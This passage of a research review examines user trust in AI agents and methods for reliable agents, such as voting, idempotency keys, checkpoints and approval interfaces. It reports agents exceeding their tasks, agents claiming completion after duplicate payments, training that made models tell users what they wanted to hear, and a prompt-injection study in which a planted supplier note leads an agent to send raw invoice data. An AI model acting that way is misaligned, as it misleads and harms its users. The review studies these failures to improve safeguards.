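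One explanation is that users learn to deal with failures. Participants who had experienced the failures also rated them 0.48 points easier to notice than those who had only imagined them, and more often suggested practical remedies such as clearer instructions or checking the work by hand. Those who had only imagined the failures were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond its task, discarded all its changes and made the correction by hand. This participant now writes explicit limits into each request and reviews every change before accepting it, but rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Users can therefore rate a failure as minor even when it causes them a lot of extra work.

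Familiarity could have a similar effect without any learning. Mittal and colleagues cite research on risky choices that found people give more weight to a risk they read about than to the same risk learned about from experience. Someone whose agent once got stuck in a loop for an hour may remember an annoyance, while someone who has only read about it may picture a ruined project. The people who lost trust in the calendar agent after reading about its simulated week might therefore have lost less if they had lived through it.

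The participants are also a selected group. They rated their frequency of agent use at 4.73 out of 5 on average, so the study included few people, if any, who had given up agents after a failure. Their absence could produce the whole difference. Suppose 100 people experience a failure, and 30 of them quit. The other 70 carry on and rate their willingness to delegate at 4. A study of current users reaches only those 70. Among people who haven't yet experienced the failure, both types are still present. If the 30% who would quit rate their willingness at 1, the average of this group is

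$$0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 1 = 3.1$$

The people with experience would appear 0.9 points more willing to delegate, about the same difference as the study found, even though the failure had not made anyone more willing.

The statistical model accounted for differences in participants' leniency and in the severity of failures, but it couldn't correct for people missing from the study. The example depends on a high rate of quitting, and the study gives no information on the actual rate. Selection probably explains part of the result, and learning probably explains another part, since the remedies that participants described are specific and sensible. To separate the two, researchers would have to follow new users over time and keep questioning those who quit. The result is good evidence that many committed users keep delegating after failures, but it doesn't show that failures do little harm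 to trust in general.

### Trust after a hallucination

Casual users also differ widely in how they react to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used language models, 49% said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

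About a third of participants hadn't noticed a hallucination or weren't sure whether they had, so some of the people whose trust was unchanged may have had nothing to react to. The survey itself caused some of the significant losses of trust by showing an example of a hallucination. At least two people who hadn't known about the problem wrote that the example made them doubt earlier answers, where they could have missed similar failures. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and was considering giving it up.

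Many others adjusted their trust to the task. One participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. Few said they used it less, and some of those went back to ordinary web searches. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to recalibrate their trust rather than abandon it. This conclusion fits most of the answers, but it fits the 31% less well. People who had already stopped using ChatGPT also had less reason to take part.

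Of the participants, 38% said they always verified what ChatGPT told them, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. These figures probably overstate how much people check, since some participants who claimed to check everything also admitted accepting summaries without checking them. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

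The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025, before most people had used an agent, and it concerned wrong answers. An agent may act on a wrong answer before the user has a chance to ignore it.

### Developers trust what they can check

Programmers have more experience with agents than most other users, and many can test the results. The newest large survey of programmers, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), appeared in October and received 30,903 responses. A question about how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents at work was answered by 14,304 respondents.

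| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports that 87% of developers now trust AI to some degree, a "huge increase" from 31% the year before. This comparison is misleading because the 2025 survey asked whether developers trusted the accuracy of AI tools. Tech.co's *Survey* reports that 33% did, down from 43% in 2024, and The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports that 46% distrusted it, up from 31%. A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could say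 in 2026 that she trusts it when she can verify the output, without having changed her mind. The new answers therefore show how much trust depends on checking, but they can't be used to tell whether trust has risen.

General attitudes to AI give a better comparison. Tech.co reports that the share of developers with a favourable view fell from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 and 60% in 2025. In 2026 it was 62%, so the decline has stopped. Among daily users it was 71%, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Frequent use may improve people's opinion of AI, but people who like it are also likely to use it more.

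In 2025, the share of developers who used AI or planned to use it rose by eight percentage points to 84%, while the share who trusted its accuracy fell by ten points. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) adds that 87% were concerned about the accuracy of information from agents. A programmer can reasonably use a tool she doesn't trust if checking its work takes less time than doing the work herself.

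Developers apply the same reasoning when they choose tasks for AI. In 2026, 67% of developers using AI had it write code in areas they knew well, where they can spot mistakes quickly. Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake can immediately affect customers. Daws (2026) similarly reports in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* that developers still use manual checks to decide which code reaches production.

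These surveys are not random samples either. Our World in Data points out that frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see its survey. Developers who have stopped visiting the site because an AI answers their questions could be missing, and they may trust AI more than those who remain.

### How teams deploy agents they can't fully rely on

Teams that build agents face the same problem as their users. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results draw on the interviews and the 86 survey responses that described an agent in production or in a pilot.

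When practitioners ranked their priorities in developing agents, 38% put "core technical performance" first, 17% put compliance first and 3% governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle, but "core technical performance" also includes robustness and scalability, so the survey doesn't show how many would have chosen reliability alone.

The teams deal with unreliability by restricting what their agents can do. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Interviewees said they set such limits because of the complexity of the task, delays and the unpredictability of an agent's plans. The limits make sense, because even an agent that would fail most hundred-step runs can get through ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time. But they help only if the person notices any mistake before the next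 ten steps begin.

Developers on 16 of the 20 interviewed teams had also fixed the overall sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need, and then identifies risks. It can decide how to do each part but can't change the order. Other teams let an agent read from live systems but not alter them, or made it work in an isolated copy until its changes passed a set of checks. About half of the agents in the survey served the company's own employees, who can catch errors before they reach a customer.

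These restrictions limit what agents can do but make failures rarer and milder. They also help explain why users' reports of agents acting out of control come mainly from coding communities, where people often let agents work for much longer.

Testing in practice is less systematic than in the repeated-run benchmarks. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring of the live product and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. Some teams couldn't obtain suitable data, and others had to adapt the agent to each client, so one set of tests wouldn't fit every client. Coding agents are easier to test because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. The team with the insurance agent might learn about an error only when it caused a financial loss or delayed a patient's treatment.

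People therefore do most of the checking. Of the 31 practitioners who answered the question about evaluation, 74% used human reviewers, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. In two of these teams, the judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample shows how often the judge's high-confidence ratings are wrong.

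Teams adapt their prompts and tests to one model's behaviour, and a newer model may break them even if it is more capable. One team kept older models running alongside the new ones for this reason.

With only 31 answers, the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events about agents. The main results also leave out teams that abandoned an agent because it was too unreliable, just as studies of current users leave out people who quit. Studying those abandoned projects could show which failures remain unacceptable however much an agent is restricted.

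A later and larger survey suggests that more teams monitor their agents than test them. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, published around the start of 2026, covers more than 1,300 professionals, 57% of whom had agents in production. Quality was the most common barrier, at 32%. According to KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report Overview*, quality here means accuracy, consistency and the avoidance of hallucinations, so this figure doesn't isolate inconsistency either. Nearly 89% had tools for recording what their agents do, but only 52% ran evaluations, which can find a failure before release instead of after a customer complains. LangChain sells products for building and monitoring agents, and its respondents may be more likely than other teams to use such tools.

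*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, found that nondeterminism also made it harder for teams to agree on what counts as success. It cites earlier research in which teams complained that the same test gave different results. For example, if a refund agent passes a test in the morning and fails it in the afternoon, an engineer may call the failure a minor fluctuation and a manager may call it a defect. To settle the argument, they have to agree on how many failures they will accept and then run the test many times.

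In a 2026 survey of AI engineers, quality was the main concern in monitoring live products, ahead of cost (AI Engineer, 2026). Among respondents who build with agents, the share whose agents could change data as well as read it rose from 52% to 89% in a year. The sample may have changed between the two years, and a person may still have to approve each change an agent makes. But teams with such agents can no longer rely on read-only access to keep failures harmless.

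## Tests of engineering methods that reduce inconsistent results

Restricting what an agent may do limits the damage from its failures, but engineers can also make the failures rarer. The refund agent needs a language model to understand a customer's message, but not to decide whether she is within the 30 days or to issue the refund.

### Fixed rules in ordinary code

Ordinary code can count the days since delivery and compare the number with 30, getting the same result every time, so the model never has to choose between "received" and "ordered" as the start date. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test of agents for changing business rules, found that its strongest entries divided the work this way, with code handling date calculations and permission checks while the model applied the policy.

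Salesforce product managers Kharrat and van Leuken describe six levels of control in a guide to the company's product for building such agents. At the lowest level, the model picks its tools from their descriptions alone. Higher levels add written instructions, company data, stored variables and fixed sequences of steps that the model can start but not alter. At the highest, developers write branches that the agent can't skip, and the model handles only the conversation between them.

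In one of their examples, a manager writes in plain English that the agent should refuse returns on orders older than 30 days, and the software turns the sentence into code. The code counts from the order date. If a shop's policy counts from delivery, the code would consistently refuse some valid returns of slow parcels, a mistake that a model can also make.

Kharrat and van Leuken recommend fixed code for payments, legal requirements and sequences of more than three steps. They also warn against scripting an agent so heavily that it becomes a "glorified" chatbot. This is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no before-and-after failure rates.

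*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent measurement. Its program, ARTIC, converts a written procedure into small steps. A Python script decides which step comes next, and a separate model call performs each step with only the data it needs. In one medical procedure, a patient qualifies for complex care if she has a high risk score or a recent acute episode. An agent that follows the text may misread "or" as "and". ARTIC checks each condition separately, and the script combines the results.

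The researchers compared ARTIC with the written instructions and with a program that a coding agent wrote from those instructions. The table gives the share of cases that one of their models, Qwen3-235B, completed correctly.

| Procedure | Written instructions | Coding agent's program | ARTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical referral | 40% | 8% | 76% |
| Customer service | 64% | 48% | 92% |
| Checking a business's identity | 48% | 66% | 62% |
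| Warehouse inspection | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Average of all 11 procedures | 60% | 72% | 85% |

ARTIC also made results more repeatable. In a test on the medical procedure, it succeeded in all ten runs on about 72% of cases, compared with 16% for the written instructions. Success rates for a single run were about 88% and 51%, so higher accuracy explains only part of the difference. The test had only 25 cases.

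Converting a procedure cost less than $3 on average and usually took under five minutes. The main drawback is lost flexibility. With this model, ARTIC did much worse than the plain instructions on warehouse inspections. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores there and on business identity to cases that need judgement, such as whether a mismatched company name is a typing error or a fake. That explains why code doesn't help, but not why it lowered the score by 30 points. The fixed steps may have left out something the model could otherwise have used.

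A company can also let an agent work freely at first, then turn the routines that prove reliable into code. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) reports that one organisation did this over eight months and cut its costs by more than 70% while its volume of work doubled. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and the method helps less when most cases are new.

### Output that has to fit a schema

A schema lists the fields an output must contain and the values each can take. For example, the refund agent might have to output "approve", "refuse" or "ask a person", followed by an order number in the shop's format. As the model generates this output, software removes every token that would break the schema, and the model picks the next one from those that remain.

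Constraining a model's output to a schema prevents malformed tool calls with little overhead. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, cite earlier work in which this method reliably enforced the structure and often helped the software that used the output. But a call can fit the schema and still contain the wrong values, such as "refuse" instead of "approve" or another customer's order number. A shop's code still has to check that the order belongs to the person asking.

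### Several answers and a vote

If sampling makes an agent's answers vary, the software can ask for several and take the most common. Suppose each answer is right 90% of the time and errors are independent. The majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.9^3 + 3(0.9^2)(0.1) = 0.972$$

With five answers the figure is 99.1%. The cost is three or five times as many model calls.

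Voting among several answers worked well in early tests on single questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that choosing the most common of 40 answers raised the score of PaLM-540B, an old Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems. Wrong answers to these problems are spread over many numbers, so the right one can win even when most answers are wrong. But a refund request has only two or three possible decisions, so wrong answers mostly agree and can outvote the right one.

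Majority voting loses most of its benefit when runs share the same errors. In the earlier product test, the agent always succeeded on 84 of 100 requests, always failed on 6 and succeeded 60% of the time on the other 10, for an overall accuracy of 90%. A vote among three runs raises the success rate on those 10 requests to 64.8% and does not change the results on the other 90. Overall accuracy rises only to 90.5%, compared with 97.2% if each run independently had a 10% chance of failing on every request.

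Real agents show similarly small gains. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required several searches. Taking the majority of three runs added between 0.1 and 2 percentage points. Mehta attributes the small gains to early wrong actions, which set a run on a wrong course and which other runs often repeat.

Disagreement between runs was more useful as a warning. When Mehta accepted an answer only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, to 87% or 88%, but the agents answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, barely improved. In a separate comparison of three models, differences between runs also predicted failure better than the agents' stated confidence, with discrimination scores of 0.65 to 0.74 against 0.48 to 0.55. A shop could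 have its clerk handle the refund requests on which runs disagree. But if those requests were as hard as these questions, the clerk would have to handle about four in ten, and the agent would still get about one in eight of the others wrong.

If the runs can act before the vote, three runs could issue three refunds. Each run should therefore only propose a decision, and ordinary code should then carry out the winning decision once.

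Using different models doesn't reliably avoid shared errors either. A vote can't choose an answer that none of the models gave. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on 17 of them, so no vote among these models could have scored above 94.8%. In practice, votes often score below their limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

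Choosing models that fail differently helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On one benchmark, the rate fell from 4.6 to 3.2 per 100 questions. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also gave slightly fewer correct answers and left more questions unanswered.

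### A million steps without an error

Voting can work much better if it happens at every step, before an error affects the next one. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used this method in their MAKER system to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). An agent that got 99.9% of moves right would have practically no chance of finishing without an error.

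MAKER uses separate model calls for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the positions of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the new positions. The software keeps asking until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

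$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With *p* at 99.9% and a lead of three votes, the error rate falls to about one in a billion per move, which gives a 99.9% chance that every move succeeds. With *p* at 99%, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance, but a lead of four gives 99%. The lead needed grows very slowly with the length of the task, so a long task needs only slightly more votes per step than a short one.

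Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. Every accepted move was correct. The run took more than three million model calls, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

MAKER also discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or have the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Discarding malformed answers instead of repairing them reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong, so a broken format was a sign of faulty reasoning. Forcing output into a schema removes that sign, which is a possible drawback.

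This puzzle differs from open-ended work. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether models can carry out a plan. Each position has one correct next move, which lets software count identical answers, and a few numbers describe everything the model needs to know. A customer conversation, by contrast, has no fixed length, many replies are acceptable, and an important fact may be in a message from last month.

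Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to test how far models can scale. A shop would usually be better off with the program. Step-by-step voting makes more sense for small decisions that code can't make, such as whether a customer who writes "it leaks" wants a refund or a replacement. Voting works there only if the model gives the right reading more often than any single wrong one.

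### Checks by tests or a second model

Before a refund goes out, a program can check whether the item belongs to the order, whether the amount exceeds the price paid, and whether the card is on file. These checks cost almost nothing, but they catch only the errors someone anticipated.

A second model can look for other errors, but it may also overturn correct decisions. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts the corrections separately from the new errors. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 1,000 refunds wrong. If a reviewing model corrects 16 of them but also reverses 2% of the 980 correct decisions, the shop ends up with about 24 wrong refunds instead of 20. In the paper's comparisons, corrections by a different model could improve a weaker model's answers, but the results didn't establish any advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

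Evidence is stronger for checking a procedure once, before customers use it. ARTIC's checker generates test cases and has a model work through each one from the written procedure and again from the converted steps. If the results differ, the converter converts the procedure again. In one case, the converted steps checked that a referral existed but not whether it came from someone entitled to make one. Without its correctness checks, ARTIC scored 16 percentage points lower. These checks can't find mistakes in the original procedure because they use it as the standard.

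### Retries that pay twice

Retrying is the usual remedy for a failed tool call, but if the call was a refund that went through and only its confirmation got lost, retrying pays the customer twice. The agent can't rule this out, because it gets the same timeout whether or not the refund went through.

Some payment systems prevent this by allowing only one refund per charge. A shop that sends refunds as new transfers, or refunds one item from a larger order, may not have that protection.

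An idempotency key is a label that makes a repeated request take effect only once. The shop's software creates the label before the first attempt, for example from the order, the item and the type of action, and sends it with the request. The payment system stores the label with the result. If another request arrives with the same label, the system returns the stored result without sending money again.

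The label has to stay the same across retries. The formula in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) includes the time period of the action, so software that recalculated the label in the next period would get a different one. Saving the label and reusing it is safer. The receiving system also has to keep the label long enough to recognize a retry. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) keeps it for 24 hours by default, so a retry two days later could cause a second payment.

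Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle such faults in 25,930 simulated runs with nine models. The six strongest models had been told to do everything exactly once. They repeated an action that had already taken effect, or was about to, at these rates:

| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| The action succeeded but returned an error | 8% |
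| The request was delayed and took effect later | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

After a timeout, a careful agent checks whether the action took effect before trying again. This prevents a duplicate if the action has already taken effect. If the request is still on its way, the agent finds nothing and sends another, and then both take effect. Li proves that no agent can prevent such duplicates through checks alone unless it knows the longest possible delay. When delays varied widely, software that waited up to an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of runs.

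Keys worked much better. When every action that needed a key accepted one, agents attached it in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents that reused the original key after a delayed request never caused a duplicate in 432 retries. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry. When software attached the keys automatically, agents did everything exactly once in 99% of runs. These rates come from runs with deliberate faults, so they don't measure how often such faults occur in a real shop.

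Many programming libraries retry failed requests without telling the model. In Li's tests, these hidden retries lowered the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%. Duplicate actions are also hard to notice, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced one.

The main limitation of keys is that the receiving system has to support them. In Li's simulation, which followed common industry practice, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one at first. A key also doesn't stop a wrong refund from being issued, only from being issued more than once.

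### Saved checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved record of what a run has done so far. If the server crashes after a refund agent has looked up the order and received the customer's confirmation, the program can load the record and continue from there. Without it, the agent would start over, ask the same questions again, and possibly reach a different decision.

There is little direct evidence for agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reviews research on workflow engines, programs that save progress and restart interrupted work. Most of that research concerns ordinary software, and the Netflix team that reported favourable results had adopted the engine itself. The closest test on agents is again of ARTIC, which stores the result of each step. Xu and colleagues took cases that agents had solved both with ARTIC and with the written instructions, then made some model requests fail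 and shortened the agents' histories partway through. The agents still solved every case with ARTIC, but under the strongest disturbances they solved 80% with the written instructions. ARTIC's smaller steps may have helped as much as its saved results.

If the program crashed after sending the refund but before the next save, it would send the refund again when it restarted, so checkpoints also need idempotency keys. If the agent has misread the delivery date, the checkpoint preserves that mistake.

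### Training for consistency

Code and keys can't help if the model correctly interprets "I want to send this back" but misinterprets "this isn't for me". A simple remedy is to write clearer instructions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that specifying the task well improved consistency more than the choice of model did. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also found that clearer instructions improved reliability, although agents could still follow different plans on different runs.

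Training can target the problem more directly. Ordinary training on instructions raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity to wording, as *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) notes. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is because standard training scores each answer separately, so it never penalises a model for answering equivalent questions differently. One of their proposals adds a score for consistency:

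$$\text{accuracy score} + \lambda \times \text{consistency score}$$

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. The accuracy score is essential, since an agent that refused every refund would be perfectly consistent.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a practical training method. The model answers several rewordings of the same question, and the training rewards each answer for resembling the answers to the other rewordings. If the correct answer is known, the training can also reward accuracy.

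Methods tested in 2026 improved consistency modestly, with little loss of accuracy. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) trained a small Llama model to give the same judgement when the options appear in a different order. Rewarding agreement raised consistency on one test from 80.6% to 83.1% without reducing correctness, though accuracy fell slightly on some other benchmarks. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), training on difficult rewordings increased the share of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in every wording. The gain came mostly from better use of knowledge the model already had. Both studies tested answers to questions, not complete agent runs.

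Rewarding a model for giving consistent answers, without checking them against correct ones, is riskier. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines when this kind of training amplifies tendencies a model already has, including harmful ones. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which the training made specially built test models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A refund agent that usually makes the mistake of counting the refund period from the order date could learn to make it every time.

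It is unclear whether consistency training reduces useful variety. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a trade-off between correctness and diversity when models learn from rewards, and eases it by rewarding variety among correct solutions. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which small models trained with rewards stayed ahead of their untrained versions on pass@k even as the number of attempts grew. The untrained models should have caught up if training had merely narrowed the others to one approach. However, the training rewarded success rather than consistency, so this is only indirect evidence about consistency training. Consistency can also conflict with personalised advice, a problem that *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through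 Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves for later work.

### The case for variation

GitHub Next argues that agents behave inconsistently because their environments vary. An agent can search for a file that has moved, or use the information it needs from a service's error response. Developers can help by giving files clear names and writing error messages that explain what went wrong and which parts of the work succeeded.

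Li's experiment supports part of this argument. Software that retried automatically caused duplicates whenever a confirmation got lost. The strongest models almost never caused them, because they checked whether the action had gone through before retrying. When a system offered no way to check, these models asked a person for help in 87% of runs where the action had taken effect despite a fault. A fixed rule could do the same, but only if a developer had foreseen the situation. The 30-point drop on warehouse inspections also suggests that fixed steps can make an agent worse.

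However, flexibility didn't stop the agents from paying twice when a request was delayed. They sensibly checked for the first payment, found none and sent another. An agent can respond only to what it observes, so the payment system has to prevent duplicate payments.

The kind of variation matters too. In the 1,140 runs in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, agents usually called the same tools in the same order but filled in the details differently. Success was significantly linked to variation in the choice and order of tools, but not to variation in the details. That result wouldn't hold for a refund, where the details include the amount and the card. Rabanser and colleagues allow developers who value flexibility to leave the scores for varied action paths out of the overall reliability score. A shop could leave them out for the conversation and the order search but still require a fixed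 result for the payment.

### The methods applied to the refund agent

The benefit for the shop depends on what causes its failures. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests and fails on 200 of them, with the invented causes in the table. The shop adds the methods in this order:

| Method | Failures it removes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and tests in code | Wrong dates and amounts | 70 | 0 |
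| Schema | Malformed tool calls | 20 | 0 |
| Vote among three readings of the message | Misreadings that vary between runs | 40 | 11 |
| Idempotency keys | Double payments | 20 | 0 |
| Checkpoints | Runs that a crash interrupts | 20 | 0 |
| None of these | Messages the model always misreads | 30 | 30 |
| Total | | 200 | 41 |

The estimate for voting is based on 400 unclear messages, each of which the model misreads 10% of the time, producing the 40 varying failures. Taking the majority of three answers lowers the error rate to 2.8%, or about 11 failures. Batch-invariant inference wouldn't remove these failures, because a repeatable answer can still be wrong. The zeros are also best cases, since they require the developers to have written every rule correctly and the payment system to accept keys.

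The failure rate falls from 2% to 0.41%. The clerk can stop checking refunds for water bottles, since the rate is now below the 1% limit for those, but it is still about five times too high for her to stop checking $600 refunds.

Most of the remaining failures are messages that the model misreads on every run, so repeating them won't help, but rewording them might. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often give the right answer only for some wordings of a question, and that letting a model reword the question helped. The shop could have the model write three versions of each message, interpret each one, and use the most common interpretation. This can correct the error if the model interprets most wordings of a request correctly but not the customer's own. A shop that runs its own model could also train it on such rewordings.

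A second model might catch half of the 30 steady misreadings. If it also flagged 0.5% of the correct decisions, letting it override the agent would fix 15 errors and create about 50. The shop should instead send those 65 cases to the clerk. Checking them would cost about $33 and save $750, since each error on a water bottle costs $50.

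## Tests of interfaces that limit the harm of a failure

Even with every engineering method in place, the refund agent in the last example still fails on 41 of 10,000 requests. How much harm those failures do depends partly on the interface. If the agent picks the wrong card and pays at once, the shop may never get the money back, but someone who sees the card number first can correct the mistake in a few seconds. Researchers have tested such designs with people supervising agents, but most experiments on regaining trust after a failure used robots.

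### Previews and confirmation

A preview protects users only if they can recognise a bad action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests that can look harmless. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

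Eighty volunteers each judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests, using one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
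| The same facts, with the relevant events linked and summed up | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The advantage of the linked summary over the plain log could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a shop would see. Suppose a shop's reviewers performed equally well on 1,000 refunds, 20 of them wrong. Replacing the short description with the linked summary would stop about six more wrong refunds, but it would also block about 57 more correct ones. If the refunds are for water bottles, stopping the six wrong ones saves about $310. The extra reading time costs about $140, and sorting out the blocked refunds costs another $230 at eight minutes each, so the shop loses money. If the refunds are $600 each, stopping the six wrong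 ones saves more than $3,600. Real reviewers would probably refuse fewer requests, both wrong and correct, because they seldom see a bad one.

The timing of a confirmation matters too. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues wrote a program that decides when an agent should pause so the user can check its work. The program uses the chance that each step is right and the time needed to check the work, find an error and redo the steps after it. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The average time was 265 seconds with a single check at the end and 229 seconds with checks along the way, which 39 of the 48 people preferred.

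The benefit of checking partway through a task depended on where the error was. Suppose a task has eight 20-second steps and the first one goes wrong. With one check at the end, the agent runs all eight steps and then repeats them, which takes 320 seconds. With a check after step four, it repeats only four steps and finishes in 240 seconds. If the error is in step eight, the earlier check only adds time. In the experiment, checks along the way reduced the time taken by about 29% when errors came early and increased it by 4.5% when errors came late.

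These figures probably overstate the benefit for a good agent, because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. The agent's own work also took 78% of the time, so much of the time saved was waiting time, which matters less to someone doing something else meanwhile. A refund takes few steps and only one of them moves money, so a single confirmation just before the payment makes more sense than several along the way.

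### When approval becomes a habit

People who approve requests all day may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agent incidents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, they had approved a command without being able to tell what it would do to their files. Like other incident counts, these don't show how risky automatic approval is.

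*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

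Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more. Even at the end of the study, fewer than half of the reviews were approvals. Habit may also not fully explain the usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than beginners, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Some may have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead.

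In a laboratory study that directly measured what reviewers miss, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed its tests in two, and passed its tests but contained a hidden defect in two. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

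Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. If a user needs an extra five minutes to check work she could have done herself in ten, she loses half the time the agent would have saved her.

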